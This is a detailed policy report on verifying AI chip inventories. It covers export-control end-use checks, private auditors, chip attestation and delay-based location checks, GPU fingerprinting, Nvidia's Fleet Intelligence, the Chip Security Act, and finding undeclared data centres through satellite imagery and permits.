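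A basic inventory only needs to establish whether the chips are there. The methods for doing this are ready soonest, but they also require the most physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that states can often make up for immature technology by letting inspectors in, if the political will exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that governments may see on-site inspections in particular as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty. Keeping chips in fewer buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, could limit the intrusion because fewer places would need foreign inspectors. Companies could still own and rent the chips as before.

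### What US export officials can check today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already inspects exported goods in person. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that a product is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as promised. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, not just AI chips.

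The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS checks a site. A specialist in the United States searches shipping and licence records for risky exports. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer visits the site and collects evidence. A supervisor rates the check as favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete it, unverified.

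Giving notice weakens the check because BIS has no general power to stop hardware from being moved in another country. A buyer who has sold some servers could borrow others before the officer arrives, and an officer who does not compare serial numbers would see the right quantity.

Checks also depend on careful paperwork, which BIS has often lacked. The inspector general examined 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the official system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but they could not find even the officer's trip report for seven. Most of the specialists did not know or did not use the guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments.

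About 20% of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 ended with an unfavourable or unverified rating. BIS presents this as evidence that its checks work. The result does suggest that specialists can find suspicious buyers, but it is a poor guide to exports in general because the specialists chose these cases for their risk. To estimate what share of exported chips is missing, an agency would have to choose some of its checks at random.

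Coverage in China is very thin. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to mainland China and Hong Kong for checks in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the rate for sensitive goods must have been higher. Follow-up was also poor. BIS managers learned from the inspector general that, of 642 checks BIS had approved over five years, 99 were still open in its system and officers had never carried out 23 of them.

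BIS has been adding staff. It had 11 export control officers abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and 12 in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). The agency's head told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and 299 enforcement positions in all (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The budget request would raise these to 65 and 669.

Even 65 officials could not inspect many data centres thoroughly. Checking 299 chips at 20 minutes each takes a team about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Officers now do most of the bureau's checks. If 12 of them did 88% of the 2025 total, as the bureau's figures suggest, each completed about 135, or more than one every two working days, including travel.

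### Private auditors and video inspections

Private companies could provide the missing inspectors. Aarne and Grunewald propose in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of certain goods hire a firm accredited by BIS. An auditor would visit the data centre, check that the number of servers is right and examine a few at random. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan in advance and could penalise the firm for not following it. Accounting firms, testing companies and chip manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

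Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give auditors a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted, if they visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. For three million exported chips, auditors would make about 2,500 visits a year, more than BIS now makes for all products combined.

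The price works out at about $3,000 a visit, which is enough for a short inspection but not for opening 299 servers. The 95% figure also seems to depend on auditors noticing a diversion once they reach the site. That is plausible if a whole shipment is missing, but finding one missing chip in a hall of 100,000 would require checking nearly all of them. The proposal is therefore better suited to detecting the smuggling of whole racks than the gradual theft of individual boards.

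A more serious problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that finds too many missing chips may lose customers, and a manufacturer that audits its own buyers has a similar conflict of interest. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors and sending its own officers to repeat a random selection of audits. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that running the programme would take 6 to 14 full-time BIS staff. According to Avellar and Grunewald, no accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

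Auditors could inspect more sites by video, with an employee carrying a camera through the data centre at the auditor's direction. Avellar and Grunewald consider this less costly than a visit but easier to fake, by staging the scene or generating the video with AI. They would keep physical inspections for high-risk exports, and suggest that signal-delay checks on a chip's location could help decide which sites need a video call or a visit.

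An auditor can make a video inspection harder to fake by choosing racks during the call and asking for unplanned actions, such as unplugging a particular cable. But a real room in the wrong country would still pass unless the auditor also checked serial numbers and location. Video is weakest for searching the floor, because the auditor sees only what the employee's camera shows and could easily miss a door. It is more useful for resolving a mismatch, when the auditor already knows which server to look at.

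### What the New START treaty offers as a model

The United States and Russia ran a similar system for nuclear weapons under New START, which was in force from 2011 to February 2026. Every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty had a unique identifier. Twice a year the two governments exchanged databases of these weapons and their locations, and they notified each other of most changes within days. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the other's data against what was at the base.

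Inspectors did not have to see every missile, because the host could not predict which base they would choose and any false entry might be discovered. An AI agreement could copy this combination of detailed lists, prompt updates and surprise visits.

An AI agreement would cover far more items than the treaty did. Each country had roughly a thousand missiles and bombers with identifiers, while Ketterby alone has 11,200 accelerators. The two governments exchanged some 25,000 notifications in the treaty's first 12 years. If an AI agreement covered ten million accelerators and 3% failed each year, failures alone would produce 300,000 notifications a year. Software could handle that many, but inspectors could follow up only a tiny fraction.

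The other big difference is ownership. Governments owned the missiles, kept them on military bases and did not sell them to unknown buyers. Companies own most accelerators, and a chip can change its owner or user without leaving its rack. A government that signed an AI treaty would need domestic laws requiring those companies to report such changes and admit foreign inspectors. A missile is also hard to hide or mistake for something else, while an accelerator sits inside a closed server that looks much like the other servers around it.

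New START also depended on continued political consent. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Inspections under an AI agreement could stop just as suddenly, so cameras and meters that keep reporting between visits would be worth installing early.

Under a treaty, governments could reduce the workload by exchanging data on racks instead of chips. Ten million accelerators would fit into about 139,000 racks of 72. Governments would notify each other when a rack arrived, left or changed owner. Each operator would keep a record of the serial numbers of the chips in each rack, to show inspectors who chose that rack.

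## Checking the identity and location of chips remotely

Inspectors can visit only a few sites a year, and the labels they read there may be false. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. A working accelerator can prove its identity over the internet, much more reliably than a sticker can. The time it takes to reply also puts an upper limit on how far away it can be.

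### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or state. It takes four steps.

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key that no other chip has. The manufacturer records the chip's serial number and a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them.
2. A verifier, such as an export agency, sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
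3. The chip combines the challenge with measurements of its own firmware (its built-in software) and signs the result with the secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's record of approved firmware.

Each challenge is new, so an owner cannot record a chip's reply and send it again after selling the chip. The owner also cannot forge a reply, though it could easily alter an ordinary list of serial numbers. At Ketterby, the fictional data centre with 11,200 accelerators, all 7,056 B200s in service could reply within minutes. Five teams reading the chips' labels at 20 minutes a chip would need 59 working days.

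A valid reply proves that a device holding the chip's key is switched on and connected. It does not show where the chip is or who owns it, and it can be trusted only if the key is secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker who extracted the key could move the chip and leave another device to reply in its place. Ansari argues that hardware for governance need not be impossible to break into, provided that tampering leaves evidence. A remote verifier can't see that evidence, so somebody would still have to examine a few chips in person.

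### How response time limits distance

A verifier can check location by timing the signed reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel to the chip and back:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server that queried it. Such servers are called landmarks, and the verifier has to know exactly where they are.

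Suppose an owner declares a chip in Thailand, and three landmarks query it.

| Landmark | Round trip | Chip must be within | Nearest part of mainland China or Hainan | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 10 ms | 1,000 km | About 830 km | No |
| Singapore | 19 ms | 1,900 km | About 1,980 km | Yes |
| Hong Kong | 40 ms | 4,000 km | Under 50 km | No |

The chip has to be inside all three circles. The reply to Singapore rules out China, but the area where the circles overlap still includes Cambodia, most of Thailand, and parts of Laos, Vietnam, Myanmar and Malaysia. The reply to Hong Kong doesn't narrow the area further, because a slow reply can come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested line.

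That result might be precise enough for an export officer, but an inventory has to record which building the chip is in. A round trip of one millisecond places the chip within 100 kilometres of the landmark, and a tenth of a millisecond places it within 10 kilometres. Results that precise require a nearby landmark and a chip that signs very quickly. Each millisecond of signing time adds 100 kilometres to the radius, unless the verifier knows the minimum signing time and subtracts it.

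An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so deliberate delay makes the location check inconclusive rather than wrong. A verifier can still misjudge the location if it estimates distance from typical internet speeds, because a private line may be much faster than the public network. Signals also travel about 50% faster through air or hollow fibre than through glass, so a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be nearly 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald add that someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements. They suggest registering each chip at a specific location and placing many landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

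Other ways of locating a chip have worse problems. Satellite signals barely reach the inside of a data centre, and an internet address gives only a hint. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China, through a monitoring tool their operators had left open to the public. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that the traffic might only have passed through China while the hardware was elsewhere. Timing the chips' responses would have helped to establish where they were.

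### Evidence that delay-based checks work

There is little public evidence on how well remote location checks work. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100s, but don't say how many sites it covered or how accurate it was. Nvidia also demonstrated its own software privately in 2025. An official quoted in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services, which could mean that it identifies the right city or only the right country.

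Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two people cited by Reuters. This shows that tracking is practical at a large scale. But tracking its own chips is much easier than checking chips that belong to someone else, who may have a reason to hide where they are.

Researchers mostly agree that timing is the best approach but disagree on how soon it will be ready. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which set out the method, found it the most promising of the methods compared. Scher and Thiergart rate it highly feasible but fairly imprecise, and allow two to four years for it to be ready. Avellar and Grunewald think about one year would be enough, partly because they would accept a system that some smugglers could evade, as long as evasion became expensive.

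El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in IEEE Spectrum, compares locating chips remotely to Apple's Find My service for lost phones. The comparison overstates the precision of remote chip location, since Find My can locate a phone within a room. Before relying on delay measurements, an agency should test them on chips at dozens of known sites, including some with poor connections, and publish how often the results fail to rule out the wrong country.

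### Recognising a GPU without a key

Tee and Happel tested a way to identify a GPU without a secret key. Their program makes different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. Tiny manufacturing differences make this order characteristic of the chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes which parts race and when, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. A verifier would later send one of those seeds and compare the reply with the record.

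They rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two test runs identified the right GPU every time.

The sample was small, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the second result is 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 wrong results in a check of 100,000 chips. Telling 100,000 chips apart is also harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel list open questions, including whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether someone could simulate a chip well enough to imitate it.

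Speed is a bigger obstacle to using fingerprints for location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of only 1% would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 kilometres. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could move the chip just as far without a visible delay. For now, fingerprints are therefore more useful as a second proof of identity than for measuring distance.

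The manufacturer would need about 100 minutes per chip to record the fingerprints at the factory. This assumes eight runs for each of 260 seeds, enough for one check a week for five years. The method uses only software, so inspectors could also fingerprint chips that companies have already installed.

Another technique with the same name identifies the type of chip used to train a published model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* describes work by UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group. Training begins with random numbers, and the way a GPU generates them depends on how many processing units it has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The group found traces of the Blackwell pattern in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models. It could not tell where the chips were, and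 the developers may have rented them legally abroad. Still, an agency could use such evidence to question a developer that had declared only older chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says these readings include power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors, software versions and the condition of network links.

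The service also attests GPUs once a day or on demand. Each chip signs measurements of its own state, and Nvidia's servers compare these with reference values and return a pass or a fail. The service can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so at Ketterby it could attest at most 63% of the accelerators. It can only monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

It is less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia's technical description mentions grouping machines by the site where the operator enrolled them, but it does not mention timing replies. If the location is only what the operator entered, it is another declaration by the operator. Nvidia's 2025 plans did include timing, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has not explained how it will verify locations for audits.

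On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the aim is to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar la ubicación de sus chips* (2026), Nvidia has not given a start date, named the chip generations covered or explained what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

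Nvidia had earlier made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that the status brings preferred access to scarce chips. That gives Nvidia leverage over companies that want to keep buying, but much less over someone who buys second-hand servers from a broker.

The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the November announcement, a tiny part of the total. An Nvidia spokesperson spoke of "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If the total were only ten million, 100,000 would be 1% of it. The spokesperson did not say which kinds of GPU were included, so Epoch AI's estimate of 6.8 million H100s, H200s and Blackwells sold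 by October 2025 may be a better comparison. On that basis the service covered about 1.5%, and the share must now be lower because Nvidia has sold millions more chips since.

Even full enrolment would not automatically give BIS an inventory. Nvidia does not receive location data from every customer that uses the software, and BIS would see only what the operator or Nvidia chose to show it during an audit. To get regular data, a regulator would have to require it by law.

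### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress since May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks for exported advanced chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chips as methods the bill would accept. The signals are the hardest to evade, and sworn statements would add little to the declarations an agency can already demand.

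The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which describes the 2025 version. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress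 still has to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

The bill would still cover only part of the world's hardware, because it applies to exports and most AI computing power is in the United States. The 2025 version would require the security features before export, which leaves out chips that companies have already shipped abroad. A national inventory would need a separate law for domestic chips.

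Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans to propose much stricter rules next year. Each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a remote check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage, when whole crates of chips are easiest to steal. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says on-site audits could cover these sites.

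A chip that doesn't respond to a remote check may have been smuggled, but honest owners also have chips that don't respond. Suppose the owner of 100,000 accelerators keeps 2% as spares and has another 1% out for repair. About 3,000 chips will then fail to respond on any given day. If the owner sold 500 chips to a smuggler, the number would rise to 3,500, but a network fault or a maintenance shutdown could cause the same increase.

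The agency can learn more by following individual chips than by watching the total. Each silent chip should have a matching entry in the owner's declaration, such as "in storage" or "faulty". After a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, the owner would have to switch the chip on, produce a repairer's receipt or let someone see the chip. An owner could then hide a missing chip for only a few months.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another option that works even for chips in a warehouse. BIS could choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had sold them to a buyer in another country would struggle to get them back in time. By the usual sampling formula, 299 requests, or 0.3% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site, would give a 95% chance of detecting that 1% were missing. The operator in one study they cite,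 of 1,056 GPUs, was already replacing about 0.45% a year because of faults, so the extra work would be tolerable. The method would be more awkward for the newest systems, in which several chips share a board, and embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas.

Location checks can show that a chip is in the right country, but they do not help determine whether the wrong customer is using it remotely. The November 2026 BIS rule on remote computing addresses that problem.

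### Objections and replies

Nvidia has long warned against building hidden access into chips. In August 2025, after China accused it of putting backdoors in its products, Nvidia denied the claim and wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Chinese internet regulator's claim that Nvidia chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown function. That same summer, a senior US official confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips to track them better.

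Supporters of the Act reply that a location check only has to confirm a chip's approximate region. It can use the signing key that newer chips already have, so it needs no secret access. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a GPU either. Inspecting the open-source program is a reasonable way to test that. Ordinary software bugs are the more convincing worry. Lava found a serious flaw in a separate Nvidia monitoring tool that let outsiders crash it, which Nvidia has since fixed. A similar flaw in a location service could stop thousands of chips from reporting at once. Foster's licensing plan would also revive the fear of remote shutdown, because a chip could not work without a valid licence.

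**Surveillance.** A record of which chips are running, and how hard, could reveal a company's training schedule. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that chip makers already collect far more intrusive data, such as power use, than the Act would require. That is true, but customers choose to share that data in return for a useful service, whereas a law would compel them. A location check needs a signature and a response time, so a law could require only those and leave the rest of Fleet Intelligence optional.

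The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The lack of published trials supports the claim that the mechanisms are untested, but is weaker evidence that they are infeasible.

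The costs look small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is less than $2 for each of the 6.8 million Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, concluded in September that signals were the cheapest of the methods the Act would accept.

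Lost sales could cost more. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict US rules on satellite exports in 1998 led foreign companies to develop satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite rules were much stricter, however, because they treated commercial satellites like weapons. US controls had also already largely closed the Chinese market to Nvidia, so Huawei's figures are weak evidence of whether a buyer in Brazil or Malaysia would reject a chip over a location check.

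**Sovereignty.** Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* asks whether other countries can accept chips that the United States can track. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* replies that companies could choose physical checks instead. Only the exporters would have that choice, so a foreign government that dislikes both tracking and physical checks would still have no alternative.

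The objection is stronger for an international agreement. If Nvidia kept the only list of keys and ran all the landmarks, a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company. Each side could instead run its own landmarks and hold a copy of the public keys. Nobody can forge a signature with a public key, so sharing the list would create little security risk, although it would reveal how many chips Nvidia had made. Huawei and other Chinese designers would have to share the public keys for their chips too.

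### Switches and transceivers

Attestation is also possible for many switches. Data-centre switches often contain a security chip that holds a unique key, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has published a procedure for checking such devices remotely. A landmark could time a switch's signed replies as it would a GPU's. But no agency appears to have tracked switches this way, and Fleet Intelligence collects readings from network links without attesting the equipment.

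Unbranded switches would be a particular problem, because a cloud company that supplies its own switch software also decides which software counts as approved. An agency would need its own copy of the reference values, or the cloud company would in effect be checking itself.

A switch could also help locate the accelerators connected to it. Signals travel 100 metres and back through fibre in about one microsecond, so a switch that measured the round-trip delay could show that a GPU was in the same building. The agency would then need precise location checks for only a few switches per site. Nobody seems to have tested this either, and each switch would need an accurate enough clock.

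Transceivers are much harder to check. Most have no secret key or network address of their own, so a distant server cannot challenge them and has to query the switch they are plugged into. Attestation can show that the switch runs approved software, but the switch will still pass on a transceiver serial number that someone has rewritten.

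## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Remote checks work only on registered chips, and inspectors can visit only buildings they know about. To find an undeclared data centre, an agency needs evidence that doesn't come from the owner, such as satellite images, permits, electricity records and tips from employees. Outsiders have already located many of the largest AI sites this way. Sites below about 10 megawatts are much harder to find, and there is little public evidence on how well any of these methods works against an owner who is trying to hide a site.

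### Leads, images and permits

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or a commercial database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Some finds are accidental, as when the analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about while looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio.

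From above, a data centre is a large, flat-roofed building that is easily mistaken for a warehouse. Analysts look beside it for cooling equipment with rows of fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China, the substation is often indoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

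Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, which is small enough to show when a building gets its roof. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of about 30 centimetres, and a recent image that sharp can cost several thousand dollars.

US data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes the owner's name and a blueprint. Total generator capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover only part of it. The owner's name may be less useful. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers operating behind obscure holding companies for as long as they can, and gives Meta's "Wildcat LLC" as an example. Local governments differ in what they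 publish, and in many countries no permits are available online.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size of a building's cooling system indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From the type of unit, its fans and its floor area, the model estimates how much heat the unit can remove. Then:

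IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They entered these figures into a model, which gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

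Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and the model's estimates were nearly right for both. For other sites it used less direct evidence, such as a known number of chips, and the model's results were 77% to 118% of those reference values. These tests probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

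The model can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat per fan. As a result, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts could see that this was wrong, but they might not have noticed a mistake that turned 60 megawatts into 120.

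The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious external fans, though a single one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

The best protection against such errors is to compare several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, including company reports, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. The resulting estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

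### From 100 megawatts to a number of chips

Suppose the cooling equipment at an undeclared site implies 100 megawatts of IT power, and the agency thinks the chips are Nvidia B200s in racks of 72. Each rack needs about 130 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for switches, storage and other computing equipment outside the AI servers, so the site would hold:

100,000 kW ÷ (130 kW ÷ 72 × 1.14) ≈ 48,600 B200s

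A B200 in these racks has about 2.53 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, slightly more than in smaller servers. The site would therefore have about 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI records almost the same ratio of H100e to power for a site in Texas, with 127,000 H100e for 103 megawatts.

If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true IT power could be as low as 71 megawatts or as high as 140, which would mean between 34,700 and 68,000 B200s. In one case out of five, the true number would be outside that range.

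The type of chip matters just as much. The table assumes 100 megawatts each time and scales the last two rows from real sites.

| Chips in the building | Central estimate, H100e | Range if power is within a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| B200s in racks of 72 | 123,000 | 88,000–172,000 |
| H100s in servers of eight | 70,000 | 50,000–98,000 |
| Google's mix of TPUs at Omaha | 84,000 | 60,000–118,000 |
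| Huawei's Ascends at Horinger | 48,000 | 34,000–67,000 |

The Omaha row comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), which estimates 199,000 H100e at 237 megawatts. It projects 904,000 H100e at 395 megawatts by 2028, so computing power per megawatt would nearly triple as Google installs newer TPUs. Satellite images would show the extra cooling, but not that Google had replaced the chips.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. That is reasonable for Google or Microsoft. For an undeclared site the owner may be unknown, so the agency's estimate could range from 34,000 to 172,000 H100e, the figures in the top and bottom rows of the table.

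An estimate this rough can still justify an inspection. If an agency set its threshold at the level in the 2023 US order, about 50,500 H100s, a 100-megawatt site full of B200s would exceed it even at the low end of the estimate. An estimate of 55,000 H100e would be less useful, because the true figure could easily be 39,000 or 77,000.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) examines a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for which Epoch AI had much less paperwork than it usually has for sites in the United States. The study estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

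Epoch AI used small details in the satellite images to work out when each building began operating. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured streaks. Epoch AI saw these streaks on the first building in June 2025. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August, roughly doubling the site's estimated computing power from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e in about three months.

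Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet operating, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch AI compared this with the capacities of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures agree fairly well, especially since generators often cover less than full demand.

The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, based on Huawei's estimated sales. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger development zone. If every rack were in use, the three operating buildings would have about 107,000 H100e.

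Ownership can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the chips at another large site in Inner Mongolia as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance.

Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large Chinese data centre. It is weaker evidence that they could find a hidden one, because Huawei had announced the project and an official ceremony marked the start of work in 2023.

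### Checking announcements against images

Satellite images are also useful for checking what companies say about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists followed Khazna's construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. By April the company had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, so an agency that relied on the first announcement would have recorded 100 megawatts of capacity more than a year too early.

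The study also describes a breach that people on the ground could not easily have documented. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. In April 2025, a photograph from an aeroplane showed 35. After a public outcry, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The estimates can be wide. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The Federation's study is not an independent test of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis.

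The study finds that images are better for following a known site than for discovering an unknown one, partly because even a very large data hall can look like any other industrial building. One set of commercial images of a country the size of Germany would cost about $5 million at the study's lowest quoted price of $15 per square kilometre. A government could afford that, but it would be harder to decide which of several million buildings to look at more closely.

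Thermal satellite images might help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can measure heat with pixels 3.5 metres across. The Federation suggests using such images to look for heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but it has not yet tested this on data centres.

### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI's database covered 13 large US sites when it opened in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

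Most of the other 54% of computing power probably belongs to companies that would declare it if a law required them to. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so it leaves out many older buildings and smaller cloud sites. It has not yet studied every large site in other countries, and some chips are still in warehouses or on lorries.

The 46% doesn't measure how well Epoch AI would find sites that a dishonest owner was hiding either, because nearly every site in the database appeared in press coverage, permit records or a company's own publicity. A method that finds most advertised sites can still miss most of the few that somebody wants to keep secret.

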